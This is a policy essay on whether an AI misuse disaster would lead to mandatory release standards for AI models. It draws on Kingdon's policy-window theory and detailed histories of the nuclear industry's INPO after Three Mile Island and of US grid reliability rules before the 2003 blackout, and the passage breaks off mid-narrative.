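# Whether an AI misuse disaster would trigger mandatory industry release standards

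## What the question means: voluntary release decisions, binding rules and crises

A release standard is a requirement that an AI model must meet before its developer offers it to the public or publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. A developer might have to show, for instance, that the model gives an amateur no real help in making a pathogen. Several large developers already run such tests, mostly under policies they wrote and can change themselves. Other industries were in a similar position until a disaster led outsiders or fellow firms to hold them more strictly to their own safety practices. This happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island in 1979, to electricity after the North American blackout of 2003, and to offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon in 2010. The question is whether a misuse disaster, meaning large-scale harm that a person or group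 deliberately causes with an AI model's help, would do the same for the release of AI models.

### What releasing a model means

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. A company can release a model through a chatbot, or through a programming interface (an API) that lets other firms' software send requests to it. In both cases the weights stay on computers that the company controls. The company can also put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, like Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. People often loosely call these models "open source", but none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open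 Source Initiative's definition requires.

The two kinds of release differ in who controls the model afterwards. A company that runs a service can log requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer, and quickly change the model for everybody. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) to remove the refusals the developer built in, and the developer will not see it happen. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but someone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

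*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. Three of the paper's eight contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so this criticism does not come from opponents of openness. The paper also points out that the developer loses the ability to trace misuse back to a source. This matters a good deal for lawmaking because attribution, which means showing that an attacker used a particular model and that it made a difference to the attack, is likely to be hardest for the models that nobody can recall.

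The same framework lists many real benefits of open models. Researchers can study a model's internals, organizations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model when its developer never would, and security teams can run it on their own machines. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A binding release standard would therefore sacrifice some benefits, and the people who would lose them have reasons to oppose it.

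### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

If a developer withholds a new model that it considers too dangerous to publish, the safety gained depends on how soon somebody else publishes a similar one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one.

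When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a higher-scoring Chinese model, had been available for download since November 4. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, an attacker could still have downloaded the more capable model, at least by this measure. A rule that covered only American developers would also have left Kimi K3.1 Pro online.

A general index is only a rough guide to danger, though. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability specifically and found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. If the leading companies withheld a model, the delay before open-weight models matched it might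 be somewhat longer than these figures, though still a matter of months, because developers can train a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs only if they have access to those outputs.

Competition makes restraint costly as well as ineffective. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants Congress to create an industry regulator for AI, argues that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. His main example in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Economists call this a collective-action problem because every firm might prefer that all of them hold back, yet each does worse by holding back alone.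 The remedy is a rule that binds all of them, including firms in other countries in the case of open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

### Four degrees of bindingness

Much of the history of industrial safety falls between "voluntary" and "mandatory," so it is useful to distinguish four degrees of obligation.

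| Degree | Who writes the rule | Who punishes a breach | Can a firm opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The firm, alone or with others | Nobody, apart from bad publicity | Yes, at any time |
| Privately binding rule | Insurers, lenders, customers or an industry body | The same parties, by withdrawing cover, money, business or membership | Yes, at a price |
| Government rule that adopts an industry standard | An industry body drafts it and an agency makes it law | The agency | No |
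| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) with statutory backing | The SRO, under a government agency that can overrule it | The SRO, with the agency above it | No |

Privately binding rules can change how companies behave. Cyber insurers have in recent years pushed clients into using multi-factor authentication and installing software updates on time, after what Thomas describes as decades of failure. He takes this as evidence that insurance can weed out the worst practices, but doubts that it can identify the best ones for a technology whose risks underwriters barely understand. The American nuclear industry's own inspectorate also belongs in this category, because it began without government supervision.

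In the third degree, the state makes a standard written by the industry legally binding. The European Union's AI Act works partly in this way, because it leaves technical standards to private bodies in which industry participants form the majority. A practical weakness of this arrangement is that when the industry improves a standard, the law may still require the old edition until the agency that adopted it acts.

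The usual model for the fourth is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Every brokerage firm must join to trade securities. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine them or bar them permanently from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. AI has a somewhat similar body, the Frontier Model Forum, to which nearly all the leading American developers belonged in April 2026. According to Thomas, it lacks mandatory membership, statutory authority and government oversight, which are most of what makes FINRA binding.

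The scale ranks rules by who backs them. This is a poor guide to how strict they are, since an insurer's standard can be stricter than an agency's.

### How a crisis becomes a law

The standard account of why some disasters change the law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. He built, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts, on an earlier model of organizations in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon sorted political life into three streams:

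- The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention.
- The policy stream contains proposals that experts, officials and lobbyists have worked out, sometimes years before anyone asked for them.
- The politics stream is a matter of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials believe the public mood to be.

Most of the time the three run separately. There may be a good proposal but no urgent problem for it to solve, or an urgent problem may arise under a government that dislikes every available remedy. When all three meet, a policy window opens, a limited period in which a previously blocked law can pass. Passing it still depends on what Kingdon calls "policy entrepreneurs", people who have put time and money into a proposal and now persuade others that it solves the current problem.

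A disaster enters the problem stream as a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out which of them changed policy. By his 1997 definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals that harm could follow. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland himself, call his study the gold standard in research on disaster policy. They also stress that he wrote of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

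The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is an example of this sequence. Congress had already done much of the work on oil-spill legislation but had argued for years without passing it. Then the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil, which created the urgency to break the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months later, in August 1990, and among other things it phased in double hulls for tankers.

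Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policymakers often turn to a new problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist in advance. In their account, many windows for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them. It therefore matters whether there is a prior draft when a crisis comes, meaning a bill, rule, set of standards or body that somebody has already worked out.

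If this holds for AI, a misuse disaster that struck when no workable release standard existed would bring hearings and speeches, and probably money for existing agencies. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters do little more than that. If a bill were already finished and its opponents were suddenly on the defensive, the same disaster could produce a binding rule within the window.

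The theory is weaker on several points that matter here. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is bitterly disputed and each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. The theory also fits slow harms less well. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition, because it unfolded over a long period and experts had expected something like it. A steady rise in AI-assisted fraud or hacking might likewise influence policy more through accumulating statistics than through any single shock. Finally, Birkland's original four types of event did not include deliberate attacks, although he later studied aviation security after September 11.

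Analysts also risk circular reasoning, since they can say that the window was open if a law passes and that it had closed if the law fails. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, defend Kingdon's framework but report that it is often criticized for this sort of looseness. One review of more than 300 articles found that researchers used the same terms from the framework but defined them differently. Kingdon set out to explain how subjects reach the political agenda, so his theory gives little help in predicting which of the four degrees of bindingness a new rule will have.

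### Focusing events and "warning shots"

People who write about AI risk more often speak of a "warning shot", and they mean different things by it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several definitions:

- A warning shot, in the narrow sense, is a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers the risk of human extinction or something comparable, by making people worry more about future catastrophes.
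- A warning sign is any event that raises concern about such a risk, catastrophe or not. Some writers use "warning shot" for this as well.
- A fire alarm creates common knowledge that it is time to act and socially acceptable to do so. The harm is beside the point.
- A trigger event, a term from the theory of protest, is a shocking and highly publicized incident that exposes a social problem vividly.
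- A Sputnik moment makes a country feel that it must change course, especially on discovering that a rival has a technology it lacks.

The newsletter The Option Space uses "warning shot" more broadly, for anything that draws the attention of policymakers and the public to extreme future risks. This includes actual harm, scientific warnings, demonstrations of what a system can do and, arguably, the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

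AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, so the accident was a warning shot only in the broad sense, but it was certainly a focusing event. If a laboratory test showed that a model could design a dangerous virus, specialists might take it as a warning shot, but it would not be a focusing event if the public hardly noticed. A criminal who used a model to shut down a city's hospitals would cause a focusing event even if nobody concluded that worse was to come. For release standards, the focusing event is the more useful concept because people can check its parts against the record without first agreeing on whether AI could end the world.

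The Option Space also compared historical crises to see which led to international agreements. Chernobyl produced two binding conventions within five months. Fukushima, which has the same top rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, produced a non-binding action plan, so severity alone cannot explain the outcome. The paper suggests five conditions: an existing institution, clear attribution, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. These are best treated as hypotheses, since they come from a handful of well-known cases, chosen partly because people in AI governance already cite them. They also concern treaties, and domestic law may need less. Still, three of the five closely match the conditions Kingdon's theory suggests.

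### Six questions for every crisis

People can explain any outcome after the fact by saying that the policy window was open, so comparing crises fairly requires asking the same factual questions about each one, whether or not a rule followed.

1. What harm was done? Deaths, injuries and money count, and so does whether the harm fell on an identifiable place or group.
2. Who was blamed? After an accident the operator is the obvious candidate. After a deliberate attack the attacker is, and the maker of the tool may escape attention unless someone can show that the tool mattered.
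3. What prior draft existed? A finished bill or a working inspectorate is worth more than a general call for action.
4. Who could block action? This might be a legislative chamber, a president, a court or an industry with good lobbyists, and in the case of open weights another country.
5. How did bindingness change? The answer is a move between the four degrees, or no move at all.
6. How many months did it take? The day on which a government adopts a rule and the day on which it can first punish a breach may lie years apart, so both dates matter.

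## 1979: Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own inspectorate

The American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate in 1979, after an accident at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On the morning of March 28 a relief valve in one of the station's two reactors opened to let off pressure, as it should, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

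Emergency pumps came on automatically and could still have protected the reactor's core. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, chaired by John Kemeny), the operators worried that the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then out of the water for long periods, and the metal casing of about 90 percent of the fuel rods failed.

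Very little of the most worrying radioactive material escaped. The commission put the release of radioactive iodine at 13 to 17 curies, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's main cooling loop. The financial damage was much larger. The reactor never ran again, and the commission had estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair it, and more if not.

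### What other people already knew

Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. One of these incidents, in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The Davis-Besse operators misread the same instruments and interfered with the same emergency pumps. They were luckier because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote in an internal memo that damage to the fuel would have been possible, "perhaps probable", at full power.

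An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, sent a similar analysis to the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed these warnings on to the utilities that ran the plants. A valve had also stuck at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and the plant's owner responded by installing the misleading light.

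A warning probably would not have reached the right people quickly anyway. The Kemeny Commission found that at Three Mile Island, reports of trouble at other plants sometimes took months to reach the person they were meant for, and that the training department spent one two-hour class a year on them. So the industry as a whole had the knowledge to prevent the accident, but nobody was responsible for collecting it and making sure every operator acted on it.

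### What the inquiries asked for

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 and made separate demands of the regulator and the industry. It wanted the President and Congress to abolish the NRC's five-member commission and put a single administrator in charge. The new agency would accredit the schools that trained reactor operators, make unannounced inspections, and impose substantial penalties on companies that failed to report safety problems. The NRC had commissioned its own outside inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. He reported in January 1980 and also favored a single administrator.

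The Kemeny Commission said that following government rules did not guarantee safety, so the industry had to "set and police its own standards of excellence", something no agency could easily order. This meant standards for management as well as equipment, independent evaluations of every plant, and a network for spreading operating experience. The commission presented these measures as an addition to stricter federal regulation, but people who cite Three Mile Island as a success for self-regulation sometimes don't mention the regulation.

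The government followed the advice only in part. At a hearing on October 31, Senator Gary Hart and Representative Jonathan Bingham both doubted that one administrator would be better than several commissioners, and the NRC still has a five-member commission. But its rules did become stricter. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the agency's response, a reactor operator had previously needed only a high-school education and two years' experience in power plants, including just one year at a nuclear plant, and could pass the licensing exam with 70 percent. Between 1979 and 1985 the NRC introduced new training standards and tougher inspections.

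### An inspectorate without a statute

The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organization in Atlanta. The fullest short description of INPO is in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which wanted a similar organization for offshore drilling. The chapter dates INPO's creation to December 1979, two months after the Kemeny report. But the Kemeny report already mentions the "recently created" institute as a possible home for the evaluations it recommended, so the utilities had evidently begun before the Kemeny commission told them to.

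The utilities had good reason to hurry, because opinion in Congress was moving toward limits on new plants. *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (U.S. Congress, 1980) is the record of the October hearing. In it, Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear safety, said that he had opposed a moratorium on new plants before the accident and now tentatively supported a conditional one. Senator Jennings Randolph said that the Senate had already voted for a limited ban on construction. To a utility with a half-finished reactor, an inspectorate run by its peers must have seemed a smaller burden than a halt to construction.

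The utilities founded INPO themselves, so Congress could not block it by withholding approval. Each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns, and a board made up mainly of chief executives oversees the organization. This arrangement seems likely to produce a weak inspectorate, and INPO may have been one for a while. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the arrangement and gave INPO more authority. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the result as an "unusual step", in which an industry oversees a body that it has also empowered to put pressure on individual members.

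### How INPO enforces its standards

Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other companies who joined for that one inspection. INPO did not allow a utility's employees to help inspect their own company.

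INPO's inspection team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, then one or two more writing up and discussing the results. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how well the plant learned from its mistakes. They avoided checklists because INPO thought these would encourage people to tick boxes. INPO now also watches plants more continuously between inspections. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes a digital platform on which a company can compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

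After an inspection the site gets a grade from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. INPO keeps the grades from the public but not from the company's rivals. At a conference held each year, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and reads out the grade of every site. This is what the oil spill commission found happened next:

| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | Consequence |
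|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 percent | Congratulations in front of everybody at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40 to 50 percent | None at the meeting |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15 percent | At grade 4, the chief executive must explain the result to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown of the plant, according to the commission |

One chief executive told researchers that the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer." The other executives may also offer practical help, such as lending staff to a struggling plant.

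Insurance adds a financial incentive to the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers plant damage, decontamination, and the cost of lost power, and it charges lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would then quickly discuss withdrawing cover, though no company had ever left INPO.

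This arrangement addresses Thomas's doubt that underwriters can tell which safety practices are best, because INPO's engineers make that judgment and NEIL uses it to set premiums. NEIL's owners also suffer if a member has an accident, so its incentives may be unusually good.

The NRC backs this system with its power to fine a company or close its plant. INPO cannot close a reactor itself, but it meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, states that INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities.

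### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

The best-known test of these powers came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company operated and co-owned with other utilities. The oil spill commission treats it as the moment INPO showed its strength. By the commission's account, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, their concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism.

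Documents from the time support the last part of this better than the rest. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric's board a letter with a chronology of the affair. The letter survives because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. In December 1985 it returned ahead of schedule and gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team back in April 1986 to check on progress, and went to Philadelphia to meet him privately. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

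The plant kept running, and INPO improved its grade slightly, from a 5 to a 4, after another evaluation in October 1986. If a 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, it did not do so here for fifteen months.

The NRC finally ordered the reactors shut down because of information that operators were sleeping on duty. The agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says that its regional office received the information on March 24, 1987, and that the order followed a week later. One of the two reactors was already off for refueling. The company's investigation later found allegations that practically every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Some had played video games. INPO had seen problems of attitude and supervision, but Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping in its entry for the shutdown.

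INPO's influence is much clearer in what happened afterwards. At the company's request, it assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The company then submitted its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. The plan blamed the plant's operators, while INPO thought the real trouble was at headquarters. In December 1987 a panel member asked the company to open its internal investigation to INPO and the panel. The company agreed to let one panel member read the material in January, but refused INPO. Pate telephoned and argued that INPO, as a safety organization, had an "inherent right" to the facts. After a long conversation, an executive let one INPO manager read the files at the company's offices. A government inspector would not normally have to persuade a company to grant access.

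Pate also bypassed the executives and told a committee of the board in August 1987 that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and probably would not. The next month INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5. Pate repeated the case in detail in a letter in January 1988. According to the watchdog group TMIA (Three Mile Island Alert), Austin resigned on February 3, after the criticism had become public. The chairman and chief executive, Lee Everett, retired in April.

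The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million. It also fined 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that this was the first time it had punished individual operators. These sums were small next to the cost of keeping the plant closed, which a company spokesman put at $300 million when the NRC approved a restart in April 1989. Pennsylvania's utility commission had ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant was running again, so shareholders could not simply pass the cost on to customers.

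At Peach Bottom, INPO, a private inspectorate, got chief executives removed, which is a more severe sanction than most regulators ever achieve. But two years of grades, letters and private meetings had not changed the company's management. To succeed, INPO needed the pressure of a federal order under which the plant was losing money every day.

### How much safer did the plants become, and why?

The oil spill commission credits the industry with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, more efficient plants, and a sixfold reduction in what it calls collective radiation accident rates. That reduction is measured from the 1980s, when INPO was already inspecting plants, and not from before Three Mile Island. It is therefore stronger evidence of decades of continued improvement than of an immediate effect from INPO's founding.

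INPO's share of the improvement cannot be cleanly separated from the NRC's. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its rules on training and inspection in the same years. Some improvements were probably due mainly to the NRC, since utilities had to meet its new standards for operators whatever INPO thought of them.

Economics is another plausible explanation. Place told E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so plant owners would presumably have tried to avoid shutdowns even without inspections. But unplanned shutdowns were also expensive before 1979, and that had not been enough to make companies tell each other about stuck valves. The same article describes 1998 modeling by MIT researchers, who found that INPO's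 work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports a real effect, although such modeling depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

GAO's audit has some of the more direct evidence. Members of the NRC teams that inspected plant management went along on some of INPO's early evaluations, and they told the auditors that INPO's evaluations were similar to their own but more comprehensive. INPO was also quick to circulate warnings. In February 1990 NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent the industry a report on the same problem. The valves were a different kind from the one involved at Three Mile Island, but this was the sort of warning that utilities had not received before that accident.

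Both inspectorates missed problems. In the mid-1980s a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. The NRC had recommended an additional pump in 1979 and then given the owner time to consider alternatives. One of its management inspection teams had visited the plant the year before the failure.

On this evidence, INPO deserves most credit for spreading operating experience among plants, which had shared little before. It probably also deserves a substantial share of the credit for the better day-to-day running of plants, along with owners' financial interests. The case for crediting it with the whole transformation is weak, because it has always operated alongside a powerful regulator.

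### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why separate companies with their own reputations would submit to an industry inspectorate, and most later writers have adopted his explanation. After Three Mile Island, utilities realized that an accident at the worst-run plant could destroy the business of the best-run one, because the public and Congress would not distinguish carefully between companies. However much a company spent on its own safety, it could still lose its investment because operators at another company's plant were asleep on the job.

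Rees found that before the accident utilities had behaved like islands or "independent" baronies. Afterwards, the threat of an unsafe utility within the industry united them. Such a threat changes the collective-action problem considerably, because it gives a careful firm a strong reason to pay for inspecting a careless one, send it help, and get its managers fired if they will not listen.

The argument explains why INPO's members tolerated intrusive inspections and had reason to be honest with each other about their grades. It also depends on conditions that other industries may lack. Only 26 utilities operated reactors around 2010. They ran a few broadly similar designs at fixed sites and mostly did not compete for the same customers, and the government could revoke everyone's permission to operate. It is far from obvious whether AI developers are hostages of each other in this sense.

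The utilities were just as exposed to each other's accidents before 1979, when nobody was passing on the warnings from Davis-Besse. They recognized this exposure because of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the prospect of a moratorium gave them a deadline for acting on it.

### Secrecy, and who relies on whom

Critics have objected most often to INPO's secrecy, which kept people living near a plant from learning what rival operators knew about it. The watchdog group Public Citizen once obtained confidential INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found a range of operating problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

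INPO officials defended confidentiality to GAO by arguing that publicity would make the inspections worse. They said employees would be less candid with inspectors, and companies would become defensive and concentrate on meeting requirements, when the purpose was to exceed them. A federal district court accepted a related argument in March 1990, ruling that the NRC could keep INPO's incident reports confidential because disclosure would make the agency less effective.

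This is a reasonable argument for keeping conversations between inspectors and operators private, but a less convincing one for keeping a whole class of safety problems from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided against publishing a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. These were a small minority, since the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, but the auditors recommended that it publish such notices anyway. Doing so would not have made INPO any less candid. Peach Bottom also weakens the argument, because private criticism had failed there for years.

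A related complaint is that the regulator relied on the industry's inspectors and did less itself. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. GAO looked for evidence of this and found little in the agency's practice at the time. NRC inspectors did their own work, and from August 1990 they had to read every INPO evaluation as a check on that work, but could not use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. GAO did find that the NRC had earlier cut its special inspections of plant management, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing something similar. The agency made roughly 6,000 other inspections each year, but each special inspection took a team of six to ten experienced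 inspectors.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, raised the more basic point that INPO is funded by the companies it judges. The usual reply is that the companies are paying for honest information about each other. That works as long as they fear an accident more than they dislike criticism. INPO (1989) also objected, in a letter to the NRC, that it was inappropriate for the agency to use performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on utilities.

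### Binding, but not by law

Three Mile Island made the industry's standards privately binding. No statute requires a utility to follow INPO's standards or even to belong to INPO, and INPO's agreements with the NRC are not legally binding. The NRC closed Peach Bottom on its own authority, and a bad grade from INPO was not the legal ground. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

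A utility can therefore leave, but it would face pressure from its insurer and other utilities' chief executives, and probably closer attention from the NRC. These pressures have been enough to keep every utility in. The industry created the body within about nine months of the accident, with no finished bill or existing inspectorate to adopt. Its judgments took much longer to have an effect, and almost nine years passed between the accident and the first resignation at the top of Philadelphia Electric.

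No law requires companies to join INPO, which could matter more as new companies enter the business. E&E News reports that some of today's reactor developers are not convinced they need the level of cooperation INPO expects. One person it interviewed said that businesses will question any infrastructure that does not contribute directly to profits. The older utilities learned from Three Mile Island why they should pay for each other's inspections, but newcomers may see less at stake.

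## 2003: the blackout that made grid reliability standards mandatory

American electric utilities created their own safety body, the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), in 1968, eleven years before the nuclear operators created theirs. On November 9, 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario had cut off electricity to about 30 million people there and in the northeastern United States. A 1967 bill would have set up a council to coordinate the country's power systems. Congress did not pass it, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of the industry's rules, the proposal encouraged the utilities to form a council themselves. NERC is now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

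NERC's purpose was to stop one company's failure from spreading to its neighbors. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official account of the disaster that later led to NERC's rules becoming compulsory, explains why this is difficult. Power lines across the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada form one connected system. Companies could not store large amounts of electricity cheaply, so generators had to produce it as customers used it. When a line fails, its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may overload and fail as well. Operators therefore have to keep the system able to survive the sudden loss of any single line or power plant. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to prepare the system to survive another.

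NERC wrote rules of this kind but could not punish a company that broke them. It relied on peer pressure and on each utility's interest in having careful neighbors. One of its later presidents called the grid "only as strong as its weakest link", which is close to Rees's explanation of why nuclear operators accepted inspection by their peers. After another blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never did so.

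### Why peer pressure stopped being enough

For most of the twentieth century, about 200 utilities each generated, transmitted and delivered electricity in their own territory, where they had a monopoly and in return had to serve every customer. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how laws passed in 1978 and 1992 opened the business to competition. Independent generators and traders began to send power over long distances, through lines that utilities had built mainly to serve their own customers. Generators that sold into the new markets had no duty to serve any particular customer and no guaranteed return on what they spent.

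Following NERC's rules costs money because companies have to trim trees, train operators, and sometimes turn down a profitable sale when the lines are too heavily loaded. Abel and colleagues point out that under competition, a company often gained little economically from complying. The benefit went to everyone on the grid, including rivals who had spent nothing.

An insurer and a federal regulator backed INPO's peer pressure. The North American grid had nearly 3,500 utility organizations, and no U.S. federal agency had authority over its reliability. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which later got that authority, mainly regulated wholesale prices and markets.

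NERC's board said in 1992 that compliance with its standards should be mandatory. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, some members of the western regional council signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. These agreements were private contracts that bound only the companies that signed them.

### Bills that Congress did not pass

In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and an outside panel appointed by NERC both concluded that reliability rules had to be enforceable, that an industry body should write and enforce them, and that this would take a federal law. NERC began to redesign itself for the role. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a twenty-year review by two FERC lawyers, reports that NERC borrowed heavily from the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations.

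Draft bills were circulating by 1998, but they differed on how much power to give regional bodies and how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government. NERC, the Department of Energy and other interested parties then merged the drafts, and NERC's board approved a common text on February 1, 1999. Its supporters included the associations of private utilities, public utilities and rural cooperatives, a group representing large industrial consumers, and the energy trader Enron.

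So the industry was asking Congress to regulate it. Several bills of the late 1990s and early 2000s contained the text, including one from the Clinton administration, but none passed. Some critics objected to the idea itself, telling Congress that FERC had no experience with reliability and would have to rely on NERC for expertise. But the bills also covered much more disputed matters, such as whether the federal government could approve new power lines over a state's objections. Most people noticed the grid only when it failed, and changing its oversight was probably not urgent enough to get these bills through.

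### The afternoon of August 14, 2003

August 14 was hot in northern Ohio, but not unusually so for the month. FirstEnergy, the utility responsible for the area around Cleveland and Akron, had handled higher demand before. At 1:31 p.m. it lost a generating unit that helped maintain voltage around Cleveland. The grid could still withstand another failure, but operators had less flexibility.

At 2:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room began to malfunction, and nobody there noticed. The computer running it switched to a backup at 2:41, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later.

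At 3:05 one of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines touched a tree and shut down. A second followed at 3:32 and a third soon after. Lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and the company had let trees grow too tall beneath all three. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the operators received no alarm for any of the failures. At 3:41 the lights in the control center flickered because the building had lost its normal supply and switched to emergency power. A minute later a dispatcher realized the alarms were not working.

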